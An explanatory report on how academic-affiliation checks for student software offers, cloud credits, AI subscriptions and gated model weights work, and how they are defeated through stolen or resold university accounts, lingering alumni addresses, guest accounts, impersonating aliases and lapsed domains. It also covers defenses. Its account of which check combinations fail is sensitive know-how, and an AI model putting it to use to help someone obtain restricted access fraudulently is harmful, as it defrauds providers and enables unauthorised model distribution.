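# Fraud against academic-affiliation checks in software and cloud access programs

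## What an academic-affiliation check establishes

An affiliation check tests whether a person currently belongs to a university or research institution. Software companies, cloud providers and AI developers run these checks online because they give students and researchers things that everyone else has to pay for or cannot get. The provider typically has to approve or refuse a person based on a name, an email address and sometimes a photograph of a student card, often within seconds.

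People get past these checks with borrowed accounts, old email addresses, invented students and forged documents. In each case, the provider concluded something the check had not tested, so it is important to be precise about what a check tests.

### What the programs give away

GitHub, which hosts programmers' code, gives a bundle of free software called a student developer pack to people aged 13 or over who are studying for a degree or diploma, including high-school and homeschooled pupils as well as undergraduates. Cloud providers give credits to spend on rented computers. Under the terms of Microsoft's *Azure for Students*, a full-time student aged 18 or over gets $100 to spend within a year and need not enter a credit card. Google's *Application guidelines* for research credits allow up to $1,000 a year for a PhD student and a single award of up to $5,000 for a faculty member or postdoctoral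 researcher.

*Start the semester with one year of Gemini, on us* (Shen, 2026) announced a free year of Google AI Pro, an AI subscription, for eligible college students in the United States. The plan normally costs $19.99 a month, so the free year is worth about $240. Eligible students in most other countries got a free year of a cheaper plan.

In a few programs, developers release the file of an AI model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, only to researchers who fill in a request form. Google DeepMind uses such a form for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of biological molecules, and reserves the weights for universities and other non-commercial organizations. Mahmood Lab, a pathology group at Harvard, sets similar terms for UNI, a model that analyzes microscope images of tissue. Its *Model Card for UNI* allows only academic, non-commercial research.

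A provider can estimate the most that one wrong approval for credits or a subscription will cost, but nobody can estimate this for a file that the recipient can copy.

### Four claims inside one approval

A provider that approves an application wants four things to be true:

1. The applicant controls the inbox whose address they gave.
2. The applicant is the person they name.
3. That person belongs to the institution now.
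4. That person will use the access as promised.

For short, these are the inbox, identity, membership and use claims. They are easy to confuse because all four are true for an ordinary student, but almost any combination of them can be true without the others. Someone using a stolen student account controls the inbox but is not the student. A current student whose identity and enrollment are genuine can still give the software to a friend's company.

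Security specialists routinely keep most of these apart. The *Glossary* that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes with its digital identity guidelines defines a "claimed identity" as what an applicant declares before anyone has tested it. "Identity proofing" means collecting and verifying information to gain confidence that the declaration is true. "Authentication" is narrower and means showing control of something tied to an account, such as a password or a device. Membership of a university would be an "attribute", a quality that someone ascribes to a person. To "authorize" is to decide on access, usually by having software evaluate such attributes. None of these definitions covers what the person does after gaining access.

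### The four usual checks

SheerID, which sells verification, offers all four of the checks in common use, and its published description explains how they work. Because this is a vendor's account of its own product, it is better evidence of how the checks are designed than of how well they perform.

In an email loop, the provider sends a link or code to an institutional address and accepts whoever responds. SheerID first compares the domain, the part of the address after the @ sign, with the institution that the applicant selected, then sends a link that completes the check when clicked. The click shows that whoever clicked controlled the inbox at that moment. Whether it shows anything more depends on whom the university gives addresses to and when it takes them back. GitHub (2019) explained that it could approve applicants faster once it had confirmed that their school's email policy barred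 non-students from using the addresses.

An authoritative lookup compares a person's details with enrollment or staff records. SheerID tries this first and names the university registrar's office as an example of a source. This is the most direct check of membership, but it doesn't establish identity, because a match shows only that a student with those details exists, and anyone who knows the details can enter them.

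With federated login, the applicant signs in through the university's login page, and the university confirms the login to the provider, usually along with a role such as student or staff. Microsoft accepts this instead of a university email address for a smaller student offer called Azure for Students Starter. A successful login shows that the applicant has access to a university account. The provider relies on whatever identity checks the university made when it created the account.

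In document review, people or software check an uploaded student card, timetable, transcript or letter. SheerID requires the document to show the applicant's name, the school and a current date, and it rejects undated cards and screenshots of emails. Google used a simple form of this check for its 2026 student offer in the Arab world, asking students to upload a picture of their university card and give a few other details (*Gemini’s Exclusive Student Offer Returns to the Arab World!*, 2026). The reviewer works from an image that the applicant supplied, so the result is reliable only if the image is genuine.

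| Check | Controls the inbox | Is the person named | Belongs to the institution now | Will use the access as promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email loop | Yes, at the moment of the click | No | Only if the university gives addresses to members alone and closes them on departure | No |
| Authoritative lookup | No | Partly: the named person exists, but the applicant may be someone else | Yes, if the records are up to date | No |
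| Federated login | No: it shows control of a university account, which may or may not include the inbox | Partly: it depends on the university's own identity checks and on the account holder keeping the password private | Yes, if the university sends a current role and the provider reads it | No |
| Document review | No | Partly: the name matches, but the document may be forged or belong to someone else | Yes, if the document is genuine and carries a current date | No |

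Better technology would not change the last column, because a check examines evidence that exists on the day of the application, and use comes later. Providers collect promises instead. Google lets researchers spend its cloud credits only on the work in their proposal and forbids using them to mine cryptocurrency. Mahmood Lab makes applicants tick a box agreeing not to distribute UNI, and it may refuse a request if the description of the research is inadequate. Reading the description probably turns away some careless or unserious applicants, but a dishonest applicant can still write a plan that sounds reasonable.

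### A graduate who left two years ago

In a hypothetical case, Ruth finished her degree two years ago, but her university never closed her email account. She applies for a student offer under her own name.

A former student can pass the email loop if her university address still works, because the address has the right domain and she can click the link sent to it. She controls the inbox and is who she claims to be, though the loop tests only the first. A program that uses the loop alone has only her word that she is still a student. Microsoft's terms for its $100 credit, for example, require applicants to affirm that they attend full time. A school's written policy may not help, since a university can forbid graduates to use their old addresses but never switch the addresses off. The IT help page of VCFA, an American fine-arts college, tells students that SheerID will not accept a .edu email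 as evidence, because such an address does not prove current enrollment.

An authoritative lookup should reject someone who graduated two years ago. The registrar's records show a completed degree and no current classes, and two years is plenty of time for the registrar to update them.

If Ruth's university account still opens, her federated login will succeed, and a provider that checks only whether the login worked will admit her. If the provider also checks her role, the result depends on the role that the university attaches to the login. The UK federation's *Attribute Usage*, guidance for institutions that share a login system, lists "alum" as a role that normally does not qualify for licensed material, while Stanford University's *What Stanford releases as eduPersonAffiliation* shows that Stanford does not send that role at all.

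Ruth can't pass document review with genuine documents. SheerID would reject a newly printed transcript because it goes by the date of enrollment, not the date of printing. It would also reject her old student card, whether the card has expired or never had a date.

Whether Ruth gets the offer depends on how the provider combines the checks. SheerID starts with the lookup, then tries the login, then the email loop if the program uses one, and then documents. Passing any one is enough. If the lookup finds no current record for Ruth, she moves on to the next check, and if she reaches an email loop, she gets the offer despite having failed the stricter lookup.

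When applicants may try two checks and need to pass only one, the pair stops no more fraud than the weaker check would alone, because the provider rejects only requests that fail both. Suppose (these figures are invented) that a lookup stops 95% of fraudulent requests and an email loop stops 40%. If passing either check is enough, the pair stops at most 40% of the fraud. If applicants must pass both, the pair stops at least 95%.

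GitHub's approach is closer to the second arrangement. It requires documents proving current student status, plus an academic email if recent applicants from the same school have verified with one. Ruth's working address would not be enough to qualify her. GitHub also requires dated proof from applicants whose school issues addresses before students have paid and enrolled. Such addresses start too early, rather than lasting too long as Ruth's does.

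Programs usually choose the lenient arrangement to avoid false rejections, which are refusals of people who do qualify. A registrar's database may not cover a student's school, and the school may not run a login service that outsiders can use. If applicants must pass every check, each such gap shuts out real students. SheerID says it switches on the email loop by default only for programs where stronger sources are scarce, and gives secondary schools abroad as an example. That seems a sensible compromise, although it puts the weakest check where the provider has the least to compare it with.

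### Hosted access and model weights

How much a mistake about Ruth matters depends on whether the provider can undo it.

Hosted access is the use of a model on its owner's computers. The owner can log this use and cut it off. With a Gemini subscription, for example, the user types a question, Google's machines run the model and return an answer, and the model never leaves Google. Google can end the subscription at any time, which sometimes upsets users who have done nothing wrong. Keverenge (2026), in *Google AI Pro upgrades are turning into a costly headache*, described complaints from students who had paid to upgrade their free plans. They said that Google had cancelled and refunded the upgrades without being asked, and that they had lost the free plans as well. These are individual users' reports and have no obvious connection with fraud, but they show that a provider can take a subscription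 away completely.

A provider of hosted access can also repeat the check, which gives it another chance to detect someone who wrongly passed the first time. On a help page for its student trial, Google told American students who had already used an earlier student offer that they must verify through SheerID to get another 12 months.

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training, and the accompanying code specifies how to calculate with them. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run, alter and pass on the model. AlphaFold 3 was trained on protein structures and other material, according to a *Nature* report in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Anyone can download AlphaFold 3's code, but it cannot make useful predictions without the weights. Some models' weights would fit easily on a memory stick. UNI has about 0.3 billion, which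 would take up about 1.2 gigabytes at four bytes each.

AlphaFold 3 is available both as a hosted service and as downloadable weights. Google DeepMind runs a public server for non-commercial use, which handles a narrower range of ligands (molecules that bind to a protein) and chemical modifications. Researchers who want to run the model themselves apply for the weights. Boston University tells its researchers that a download link arrives by email after approval. Monash University, in its *AlphaFold 3* guide, tells researchers to copy the weights onto the university's computing cluster. The model then runs on machines that Google does not operate, and Google has no log of what anyone runs on it.

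Blocking a user achieves much less once they have downloaded the model. Hugging Face's *Gated models* describes how developers who publish models on its site can require users to request access. By default, the site approves every request automatically once the user shares a username and email address. Developers can choose to approve requests by hand, and under either setting they can block a user later. A block closes the download page to the user, but it does not delete copies the user has already downloaded or shared. Meta had this problem in 2023. It had approved only selected researchers to use its language model LLaMA, but a copy spread across the internet, CyberScoop reported.

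Google DeepMind puts a unique identifier in each AlphaFold 3 weights file and keeps a record of the matching request, so investigators could trace a leaked copy to a particular request form. The usefulness of that form depends on whether the name on it was real, and the leaked copy keeps working while they investigate.

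## Stolen and resold university accounts

A stolen university account belongs to a real person, often a current student, and the university's records will confirm this. The only false claim is that the person using the account is its owner, and sending a confirmation link or code to the address doesn't test that claim.

Sellers have advertised such accounts openly for more than a decade. How many of the advertised accounts work is much less certain.

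### How an account reaches a stranger

Phishing is the most familiar way to steal these accounts. A message that seems to come from the university's IT help desk links to a fake login page, which records the victim's password. According to the FBI's *Compromised US Academic Credentials Identified Across Various Public and Dark Web Forums* (2022), criminals cloned university login pages in 2017, and similar attacks increased during the pandemic.

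Springer, Senkowski and colleagues (2026), in *A Case Study of a Phishing Cluster Targeting German Universities*, traced one such operation from March 2020 to October 2023. They began with messages sent to their own university, then searched an archive of scanned web pages for login forms that looked the same. They found 270 phishing sites, 164 of which had an identifiable target. The targets included 93 universities in 14 countries, 58 of them in Germany, or about 14% of German universities. The operation was still running in April 2026.

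The phishers sent their messages from real accounts at other universities, which they had probably stolen earlier. Academics expect mail from other universities, so each stolen account made the next theft easier. In one case, 11% of a university's staff and students received the messages within 14 days.

These figures count the universities that phishers targeted, and nobody knows how many people entered a password. The study offers no direct evidence of fraud against student offers. Springer and colleagues saw the stolen accounts send more phishing and bulk spam, but they monitored outgoing mail, and a claim on a student offer would mostly show up in incoming mail.

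Thieves break into other accounts by trying passwords stolen from unrelated websites, which works when the owner has reused one. *A Two-Decade Retrospective Analysis of a University's Vulnerability to Attacks* (Nisenoff, Golla and colleagues, 2023) measured this risk at the University of Chicago, which had kept a scrambled record of every password its members had used since late 2002. The researchers gathered leaked passwords from hundreds of breaches and added likely variations, such as a capital letter or an exclamation mark at the end. The university's security staff then compared these guesses with the record. At least one guess matched a past or present password for 32.0% of the 14,328 accounts whose university address appeared in the leaks, and a guess matched the current password for about 5%.

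Thieves had already exploited some of these accounts. On September 30, 2019, the security staff saw suspicious activity on 134 accounts whose passwords the researchers later guessed. All 134 appeared in a leak from Chegg, a homework-help site. A public breach-notification service had listed the leak about six weeks earlier. Several people who answered the researchers' survey did not remember having a Chegg account.

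Malware can also copy passwords from a student's computer. A security manager at Jisc, which runs Britain's academic network, told Times Higher Education that universities can neither see nor control what is on students' own laptops (*Tens of thousands of university account logins found on dark web*, 2026).

Some students give their university login to someone they pay to write and submit an assignment. *Universities exposed to account takeover risk from contract cheating services* (Labrecque, 2026) describes this practice, which investigators at Okta, a company that sells login software, found in the United States, Canada and Australia. The student may also approve the second login step on their own phone. In Labrecque's example, the student pays $75 for the assignment, and the service then threatens to report the cheating unless the student pays another $1,000.

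By then the service has had full access to a current student's account. Labrecque lists the resale of goods bought at a student discount among the possible consequences, but Okta's investigators had not seen these groups move from extortion to other abuses. The handover is well documented, but the use of these accounts to get past affiliation checks is so far a reasonable guess.

### Why an email loop cannot notice

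In an email loop, a thief's click looks the same as the owner's. Most of the evidence that could distinguish them is in the university's login records. Labrecque describes sessions that someone starts in one country and the student approves from another, accounts that appear on two continents within an impossibly short time, and single phones that serve as the second login step for several students. The software company that emailed the link sees none of this. It might see roughly where the click came from, but students travel and study abroad, so a foreign click is weak evidence of theft.

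Federated login has the same weakness once the stranger gets through the university's login page.

### The 2014 and 2017 market studies

In 2014, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks searched Taobao, a large Chinese shopping site, for the Chinese equivalent of "edu mailbox". Their report, Unit 42's *Stolen Email Accounts of World's Top Universities*, counted 99 listings for accounts from 42 universities in ten countries. Nineteen of the universities were in the United States and 14 were in China and Hong Kong. Prices ranged from ¥0.98 (about $0.16) to ¥2,400 (about $391).

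Sellers advertised the accounts for joining software developer programs, getting student discounts and reading academic databases. The most popular type, which its seller presented as a Microsoft student developer account for Windows phones, had sold at least 569 times. This is one of the few figures in this field that measures purchases, although it doesn't show how many buyers got what they wanted.

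One seller told Unit 42 researchers that every account he sold belonged to an active student, who would keep using it alongside the buyer. The researchers could not confirm this. They bought one address, which worked within four hours, but it was a new mailbox made to order, so the purchase did not show whether the stolen accounts worked. The only evidence that they did was the sellers' guarantees and some favorable reviews.

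In 2017, the Digital Citizens Alliance, a Washington non-profit that campaigns on internet safety, announced that a security firm called ID Agent had found 13,930,176 email addresses and passwords from the 300 largest American universities and colleges. Nextgov's *14M University Email Accounts for Sale on Dark Web* gave asking prices of $3.50 to $10 each.

The announcement, which Dissent (2017) published in full in *Cyber Criminals Sharing Millions of Higher Education Institutions’ E-mails and Passwords*, acknowledged that nobody had checked whether the passwords worked, and pointed out that trying to get into other people's accounts is illegal. It also acknowledged that the total included invented addresses and addresses on lookalike domains that no university controlled. The count covered everything ID Agent had found since 2009, whether or not anyone was still selling it.

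The total probably also includes many duplicates and addresses of former members. *Are you searching for stolen US University email credentials?* (Paganini, 2017) reports that ID Agent found 2.81 addresses for every current student and employee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Higher Ed Dive took the ratio to mean that sellers can sell the same address several times.

The timing of the increase is another reason for caution. ID Agent's running total was 2.8 million entries in 2016, so it grew by about 11 million in a single year. Nextgov reported that the researchers attributed the increase to a series of huge breaches at other websites where people had registered with their university address. The passwords stolen in those breaches were for the other websites, so each one opens a university account only if the owner used the same password there and has not changed it since.

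So 13.9 million is best read as an upper limit on the number of working accounts ID Agent had found. The Chicago results give a rough idea of how much lower the true number might be. If every entry were a separate, genuine address and the Chicago rates held everywhere, about 4.5 million entries would have led to a password the owner had used at some point, and about 700,000 to a current one. Both assumptions are doubtful. The Chicago team also tried hundreds of password variations on some accounts, which a casual buyer would not do.

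Password reuse rates also differ widely between universities. Help Net Security's *Stringent password rules lower risk of personal data breaches* described a comparison of 22 universities by researchers at Indiana University. Indiana required passwords of at least 15 characters, and 99.98% of its users did not reuse them elsewhere. At universities with looser rules, the reuse rate may have been as high as 40%. A single national percentage would therefore mean little, even if someone had measured it.

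The Chicago team guessed the current passwords of 3,618 accounts. Alumni held 2,607 of them and current students only 66. A seller with a list like that has few current students' accounts to offer, though an email loop may let the alumni through, as it did Ruth.

### The trade since 2017

Jisc's *Threat intelligence reveals increase in compromised credentials on the dark web* reported over 144,000 username and password combinations from British education and research in the year to June 2026. The monthly number ranged from 3,500 to 26,300 and trended upward. Jisc did not say how many still worked, and it sells security services to the institutions it was warning.

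Official figures are not much more reliable. In its 2022 notice, the FBI described more than 36,000 .edu addresses with passwords on a messaging platform, but said some might be duplicates. A British government survey found that 98% of higher education institutions had identified a breach or attack in the past year, according to Times Higher Education's *Cyberattacks against universities becoming ‘more prevalent’* (2026). That figure counts institutions, so it can't show how many accounts were stolen or resold.

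Current prices for university accounts are scarce. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* (2026), a security company's survey of shops that sell online accounts, includes one that offers .edu accounts. Prices across the whole shop start at ¥9.9 (about $1.37), but the survey gives no separate price for university accounts. TechRadar's *FBI.gov email accounts are being sold online* gives a price of $40 for some stolen government email accounts, which are a different product.

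| Source of the price | Kind of source | What sellers offered | Asking price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42, 2014 | Security company | University email accounts, stolen or made to order | $0.16 to $391 |
| Nextgov, 2017 | News report on figures from a campaign group and a security company | .edu addresses with passwords | $3.50 to $10 |
| FBI, 2022 | Official notice, not audited | Access to American university networks | A few dollars to several thousand |
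| DomainTools, 2026 | Security company | Email accounts of several kinds, .edu among them | From $1.37 across the shop |

The products in the table differ too much for their prices to show a trend. Someone who pays thousands of dollars for access to a university's network presumably wants more than a student discount. These are all asking prices, so they are weak evidence of what buyers paid or how often the goods worked.

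Some accounts sold as stolen never belonged to anyone. A hacktivist who had posted thousands of .edu logins online told the Digital Citizens Alliance that most sellers create the addresses they sell. This is one person's claim, but it is consistent with Unit 42's purchase. It is also consistent with a preliminary investigation in *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (Shan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which found that people can still obtain or generate some educational mailboxes in bulk. One way to generate a mailbox is to enroll an invented student.

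### What limits the trade

A buyer who wants to use a university account for months has to keep the owner and the security staff from noticing. Someone who only has to click a confirmation link needs the inbox for just a few minutes, so some defenses do almost nothing to stop them.

Multi-factor login still works against a stranger who logs in only briefly. It requires a second proof, such as a prompt on the owner's phone, when the stranger tries the password. The Digital Citizens Alliance's *College Students* (2017) recommended it because it still protects an account after someone has sold the password. Springer and colleagues thought it would have made the German phishing operation far more difficult, and perhaps impossible.

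Two-factor authentication doesn't keep outsiders out of an account when the owner helps them get in, as the essay services' customers do. It also doesn't protect accounts for which the university doesn't require it. The University of Chicago had recently made it compulsory for current students, faculty and staff, but most of the accounts with guessable passwords belonged to alumni.

Password resets come too late in many of these cases. Chicago's security staff lock an account and force a new password when they see suspicious activity, but by then an intruder has already used it. When the researchers guessed the current passwords of accounts that showed no sign of a break-in, the university gave the owners 14 days to change them. Without prompting, owners take far longer. After the 2012 LinkedIn breach, it took seven and a half years for half of the vulnerable Chicago passwords to be changed.

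A password reset also doesn't revoke what the stranger has already obtained. The university has no particular reason to tell a software company that a student's account was stolen, so the subscription continues until the company checks again. If the program gave out model weights, the stranger may have downloaded them before the reset.

The receiving program can protect itself by accepting each university address only once. If the owner or an earlier buyer has already claimed the offer, the program will refuse the next request, however quickly it arrives. This hurts sellers who sell one address to many people for the same offer. But the first buyer to use the address before its owner does gets through, and can use it again at every other program the owner hasn't joined. The owner may also apply months later and be told that they have already had their free year. Repeating the email loop won't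 correct this false rejection.

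## Alumni, guest and alias addresses, and lapsed domains

A person can get past an email loop dishonestly without stealing an account. Universities give working addresses to graduates, contractors and visitors, and many let people choose the name before the @ sign. Universities have sensible reasons for these practices, but an outside company that sees only the address often can't tell a former student or a contractor from a professor.

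### Graduates who keep their address

Under University of Pittsburgh policy, Ruth would have kept her old address. Students who graduated in spring 2015 or later keep the same @pitt.edu address as long as they log in at least once every 180 days, according to the university's *Frequently Asked Questions About Alumni Accounts and Email*. Eligible retirees also keep theirs, but staff who leave for other reasons do not.

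The University of Pittsburgh let graduates and retirees keep their @pitt.edu addresses instead of moving them to a separate domain such as @alumni.pitt.edu. Jay Graham, an enterprise architect there, described this policy in a message to a mailing list for university security staff, quoted in *Re: Alumni and Retiree Email Question* (Beane, 2019). He was asking for advice because a graduate or retiree had used their account to send "bad" emails, which affected the university's reputation.

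Other universities have been cutting back on alumni email. The University of Colorado Boulder started a program called Email for Life in 2005, and Colorado Public Radio's *CU alumni are losing their @colorado.edu emails* (2026) reported that it would end on August 31, 2026. The University at Buffalo limited new graduates to six months of access, according to its *UBmail access for alumni to be retired* (2025). Duke University's *About upcoming changes to the Duke Alumni Email Service* gives January 31, 2027 as the closing date for its alumni addresses. Stanford University gives recent graduates a login without a mailbox, according to its *SUNet ID Overview, Eligibility, and Services*.

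| University | What a new graduate keeps | For how long | Can an outsider tell the address from a professor's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Pittsburgh | The same @pitt.edu address | Indefinitely, with a login every 180 days | No |
| University of Colorado Boulder | The same @colorado.edu address | One year for the spring class of 2026; formerly for life | No |
| University at Buffalo | The same @buffalo.edu address | Six months | No |
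| Duke University | The same @duke.edu address | One year | No |
| Stanford University | A login without an @stanford.edu mailbox | Five years | There is no mailbox to check |

Duke is closing its alumni email service because other email providers increasingly reject the messages it forwards. The change makes graduates slightly harder to recognize. Alumni addresses end in @alumni.duke.edu, which any software company can recognize as a graduate's, but the student addresses that new graduates keep for a year end in @duke.edu. George Mason University is keeping a forwarding service but moving its alumni to @gmualumni.org, which makes their status clear to outsiders.

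Even a short extension can matter when a program gives away a year at a time. A graduate who keeps an address for one year and claims a year's subscription on the last day will have the subscription until two years after graduation. Stanford's graduates can't use the login they keep to answer an email loop, but a federated login might still admit them, as it could Ruth.

Universities originally kept these accounts open to stay in touch with their graduates. The University of Connecticut used to delete student accounts about six months after graduation. *Students will now retain UConn email addresses forever* (The Daily Campus, 2016) reported that the university made the accounts permanent after frequent requests from students and administrators. Its chief information officer said the university had long wanted to maintain a lasting relationship with graduates through email, and that the cost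 had once been substantial.

Security and cost are now leading some universities to close alumni accounts. Attackers have used University of Pittsburgh alumni accounts to send tens of thousands of phishing messages, according to the university's *Enhancing Security By Deactivating Unused Alumni Computing Accounts* (2024). The University of Birmingham, in Britain, announced that it would close its alumni accounts in September 2026 after intruders got into some of them. Its *Important information* acknowledges that nobody monitored the accounts day to day and that they lacked compulsory multi-factor login.

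Colorado's spokesperson said that adding a second login step for alumni would greatly increase costs. Pittsburgh added one in fall 2025 and kept the accounts. The second step makes the accounts harder to steal, but they still belong to graduates, so it doesn't help a company verify who is a student.

Colorado reported that it had 320,000 living alumni and that 7.5% of them had logged in during the previous year, which is about 24,000 people with a working university address and no current enrollment. Nobody has counted how many used that address to claim student offers. One graduate told Colorado Public Radio that he had used such offers early on, but that the websites now use outside services to check. Bucknell University's *Alumni Account Deactivation* tells graduates to identify any subscriptions they get at a discount through their Bucknell address, so the university evidently expects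 some graduates to have them.

### Visitors and contractors

Some people with university email addresses have never studied or taught at the university. According to Stanford University's *Sponsored Services*, people such as contractors, consultants, temporary staff and visiting faculty can have an account if a faculty member, manager or other authorized person sponsors them. A full sponsored account includes an @stanford.edu mailbox. Each sponsorship lasts at most a year, and the sponsor's department pays a monthly fee.

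The University of California, Santa Cruz offers similar accounts free of charge. According to the university's *Sponsored Accounts*, a faculty or staff member must request and renew them, and the IT department approves a request only if the recipient has a proven affiliation and needs the account for university work. Such accounts exist because a visiting scholar can't do much on campus without email and Wi-Fi.

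Sponsored guest accounts have tighter controls than most alumni accounts, because someone at the university has to vouch for the holder and, at Stanford, access has an end date. But an outsider can't see these controls in the address. According to Stanford's *How to Create a SUNet ID From a Sponsorship Invitation*, invited guests choose an account name, and those who qualify for email get an address made from that name and @stanford.edu, as a professor would.

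Whether approving a guest is a mistake depends on the program. A cloud provider may want to support a visiting professor but not a consultant working on the payroll system. Stanford offers discounted software to regular members but not to sponsored guests. A software company that only checks whether an applicant can receive email at a university address has no access to the records that distinguish the two groups, so it may give a guest a discount that Stanford would refuse.

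### Aliases that carry someone else's name

An alias is an extra address that delivers mail to an existing inbox. Someone whose official address is made up of initials and numbers might add an easier-to-remember one with their full name. The University of Pittsburgh's *Email Aliases Personalizing Your Pitt Email Address* also suggests using an alias for a student club, or separate ones for students and research colleagues.

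Students, faculty, staff and holders of sponsored accounts at the University of Pittsburgh can each create up to two email aliases, first come, first served. The rules forbid impersonating another person, and the security team may revoke an alias without notice. Users cannot delete aliases themselves, and the university's *Accessing Email and Other Alumni IT Services* says that aliases graduates created as students will still be active.

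Universities differ in how much they check before an alias starts working. Carnegie Mellon allows one alias per person, and its request page immediately confirms whether the chosen alias meets the criteria (*Email Alias (@CMU.EDU)*). The University of Hawaii requires the surname in a first-and-last-name alias to match the holder's legal surname on record (*May I pick any name for my first.last email alias?*). This rule should stop most attempts to pose as a particular professor, except by someone with the same surname.

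To an outsider, an alias looks like any other university address. Unlike an alumni address, it can also seem to confirm an identity that nobody has checked, because people tend to read the name before the @ sign as the account holder's.

### The fake reviewers at AI conferences

Dishonest researchers have exploited this to review their own papers. The best account comes from OpenReview, a nonprofit whose website handles peer review for more than 2,000 conferences and workshops, including most of the leading ones in AI. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) describes what OpenReview's staff found in investigations between February and April 2024 and again in April 2025. Three of the four authors work there and the fourth, Shah, sits on its board, so they had direct access to the evidence. However, nobody outside OpenReview has audited their count.

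AI conferences are vulnerable because they need so many reviewers. Some receive tens of thousands of papers at a single deadline and must assign a comparable number of reviewers within a few days. Many recruit through open sign-up forms, where volunteers give their employer, publications and contact details. The organizers then judge whether someone with that record is qualified.

The staff found 94 reviewer profiles with fake identities, including some for the senior reviewers who oversee others. In the scheme Shah and colleagues describe, a dishonest researcher signed up under another researcher's name, giving that person's employer and publications but an email address the impostor controlled. The organizers correctly concluded that the named person was qualified. The impostor, who had submitted papers under his or her real name, then tried to get assigned to review them and recommend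 them. Some impostors created several profiles to improve their chances, and others may have traded favorable reviews with an accomplice.

All 94 addresses had passed an email loop. Ninety-two were at reputable universities, and two were at .edu domains of institutions that no longer exist. In many cases, the impostor had access to a genuine university account and created an alias resembling the name of someone else at the same university. An accomplice at another university could also create such an alias. Shah and colleagues don't say exactly how many cases involved aliases or name the universities.

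An alias of this kind also defeats the obvious next check, comparing the domain with the employer the applicant named. The two match because the impostor chose a victim at the university that issued the address. The checks correctly established that the applicant controlled the inbox and that the inbox was at the right university, but not that the applicant was the person named.

The 94 fake profiles can't be converted into a fraud rate without a reliable count of all profiles. Retraction Watch's *University email addresses no longer effective bulwark against fake peer review* (2025) described the pool as "thousands" of profiles, and Shah and colleagues give no total. Some fakes presumably escaped notice. The number of people involved is also unknown, since one person could create several profiles.

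OpenReview can't calculate a catch rate for email loops from the 94 fake reviewers either. It would also need to know how many impostors gave up or failed because they couldn't get a suitable address, and the 94 don't include those people because they never became reviewers.

Shah and colleagues recommend that platforms check an applicant's publications as well as the email address. A platform can check whether the applicant is using the same address or account that was used to submit the earlier papers. It can also ask applicants to log in through ORCID, a registry that gives researchers permanent identifiers, and compare their identifier with the one on those papers. ORCID doesn't verify identity or prevent duplicate registrations, so the login is evidence only when the identifier matches published work.

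They suggest that an established researcher vouch for anyone new to a platform and face consequences if the newcomer cheats. They also advise platforms to look closely at profiles created just before a deadline, remove duplicates regularly and consider ordinary anti-fraud signals such as IP addresses. OpenReview had already adopted several of these recommendations. Conferences often copy reviewer lists from year to year, so an impostor missed once may keep getting invitations.

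They ask universities to monitor aliases, giving the example of someone other than Alan Turing creating an address in his name. They also want universities to let outsiders verify who owns an address and to investigate reports of identity theft thoroughly. Verification seems especially useful because the university, unlike the platform, knows which account an alias belongs to.

Checking publications would suit programs for established researchers, but most undergraduates have none to check. Even at OpenReview, new profiles with an institutional address become active automatically, while others can wait up to two weeks for moderation, according to *How to Complete Your OpenReview Profile*, ECCV's guide for its 2026 computer vision conference. Shah and colleagues point out that a surprising number of legitimate reviewers have no institutional address, so the delay also affects some honest people.

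### Domains that outlive their institutions

The two .edu addresses of defunct institutions are a different case because nobody can currently study or work there, so the membership claim is false for everyone who holds such an address. The email loop can still succeed as long as someone keeps the domain's mail working. Shah and colleagues do not explain how the impostors obtained these two addresses.

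The rules for .edu domains are stricter than those for most others, but they leave gaps. EDUCAUSE, an association for university IT, runs the registry under an agreement with the US Department of Commerce. An institution must be based in the United States and hold full accreditation both when it applies and when it renews. Under EDUCAUSE's *Eligibility*, anyone who registered a domain before October 29, 2001 can keep it without meeting the current requirements, provided they renew it and follow the other rules. A newer domain could presumably also stay active after its college closes, until the next renewal.

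EDUCAUSE's *.edu Policy Rules and Procedures* forbids domain holders, including former colleges, from selling, leasing or otherwise transferring their domains, and EDUCAUSE will act on a violation however long ago it began. But EDUCAUSE doesn't limit how holders use their domains, even commercially, and it lets them set their own policies, so its rules don't stop a college from giving addresses to people who aren't students.

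Outside .edu, a new domain can look academic without any institution behind it, so a program shouldn't approve a domain because of its ending alone. In May 2024, Inside Higher Ed reported on fake websites for closed colleges, some of which had shut nearly a decade earlier. Their addresses ended in .college, .education or .university, which anyone can register. The sites asked for application fees and personal details, but there is no sign that anyone used them to claim software.

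### Lists of academic domains

Requiring a .edu address also excludes most of the world's universities. French universities use .fr, and many genuine institutions elsewhere use .com or .net. In a complaint titled *Support Bot Loop* on the forum of Cursor, an AI coding tool, one user claimed that a support bot had rejected an address from a French public university and asked for a .edu one.

Many programs therefore use lists. Lee Reilly wrote a small free program called Swot, which checks whether a domain belongs to a college or university, and GitHub came to base its student verification on it. Volunteers supplied most of the entries. Swot includes lsmu.com, the domain of a medical university in Ukraine, and excludes america.edu, which someone registered before the .edu rules tightened in 2001. Excluded domains like america.edu are on a separate list, and a comment in the program's code (*lib/swot.rb*)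 describes them as domains that "snuck into the edu registry".

Reilly warned users that a match doesn't show whether someone is a student, a professor, a graduate or an outside contractor. He recommended watching for surges of requests from one school, which might mean someone had found a loophole. He archived the project in September 2025 and directed people to a version maintained by JetBrains, which makes programming tools and offers them free to students and teachers.

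Anyone can propose an addition to JetBrains' list, and staff review each one by hand. According to JetBrains' *swot*, the institution must teach at least one computing-related course that lasts a year or more, and schools that offer only primary or secondary education do not qualify. An online institution without a physical campus must also give its students dedicated addresses that last only until graduation. Where graduates or research staff share the main domain, JetBrains encourages people to list separate subdomains for students and teachers.

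These conditions suit JetBrains, but other companies use the list for their own purposes. For example, the free software package *is-academic-email* lets any developer check addresses against the list. A company offering laboratory software might then turn away students from a genuine university that doesn't teach computing. JetBrains also excludes parts of some universities. Its staff told a student in Turkey, in the support forum thread *Free License for University Students*, that they did not accept Anadolu University's Faculty of Open Education.

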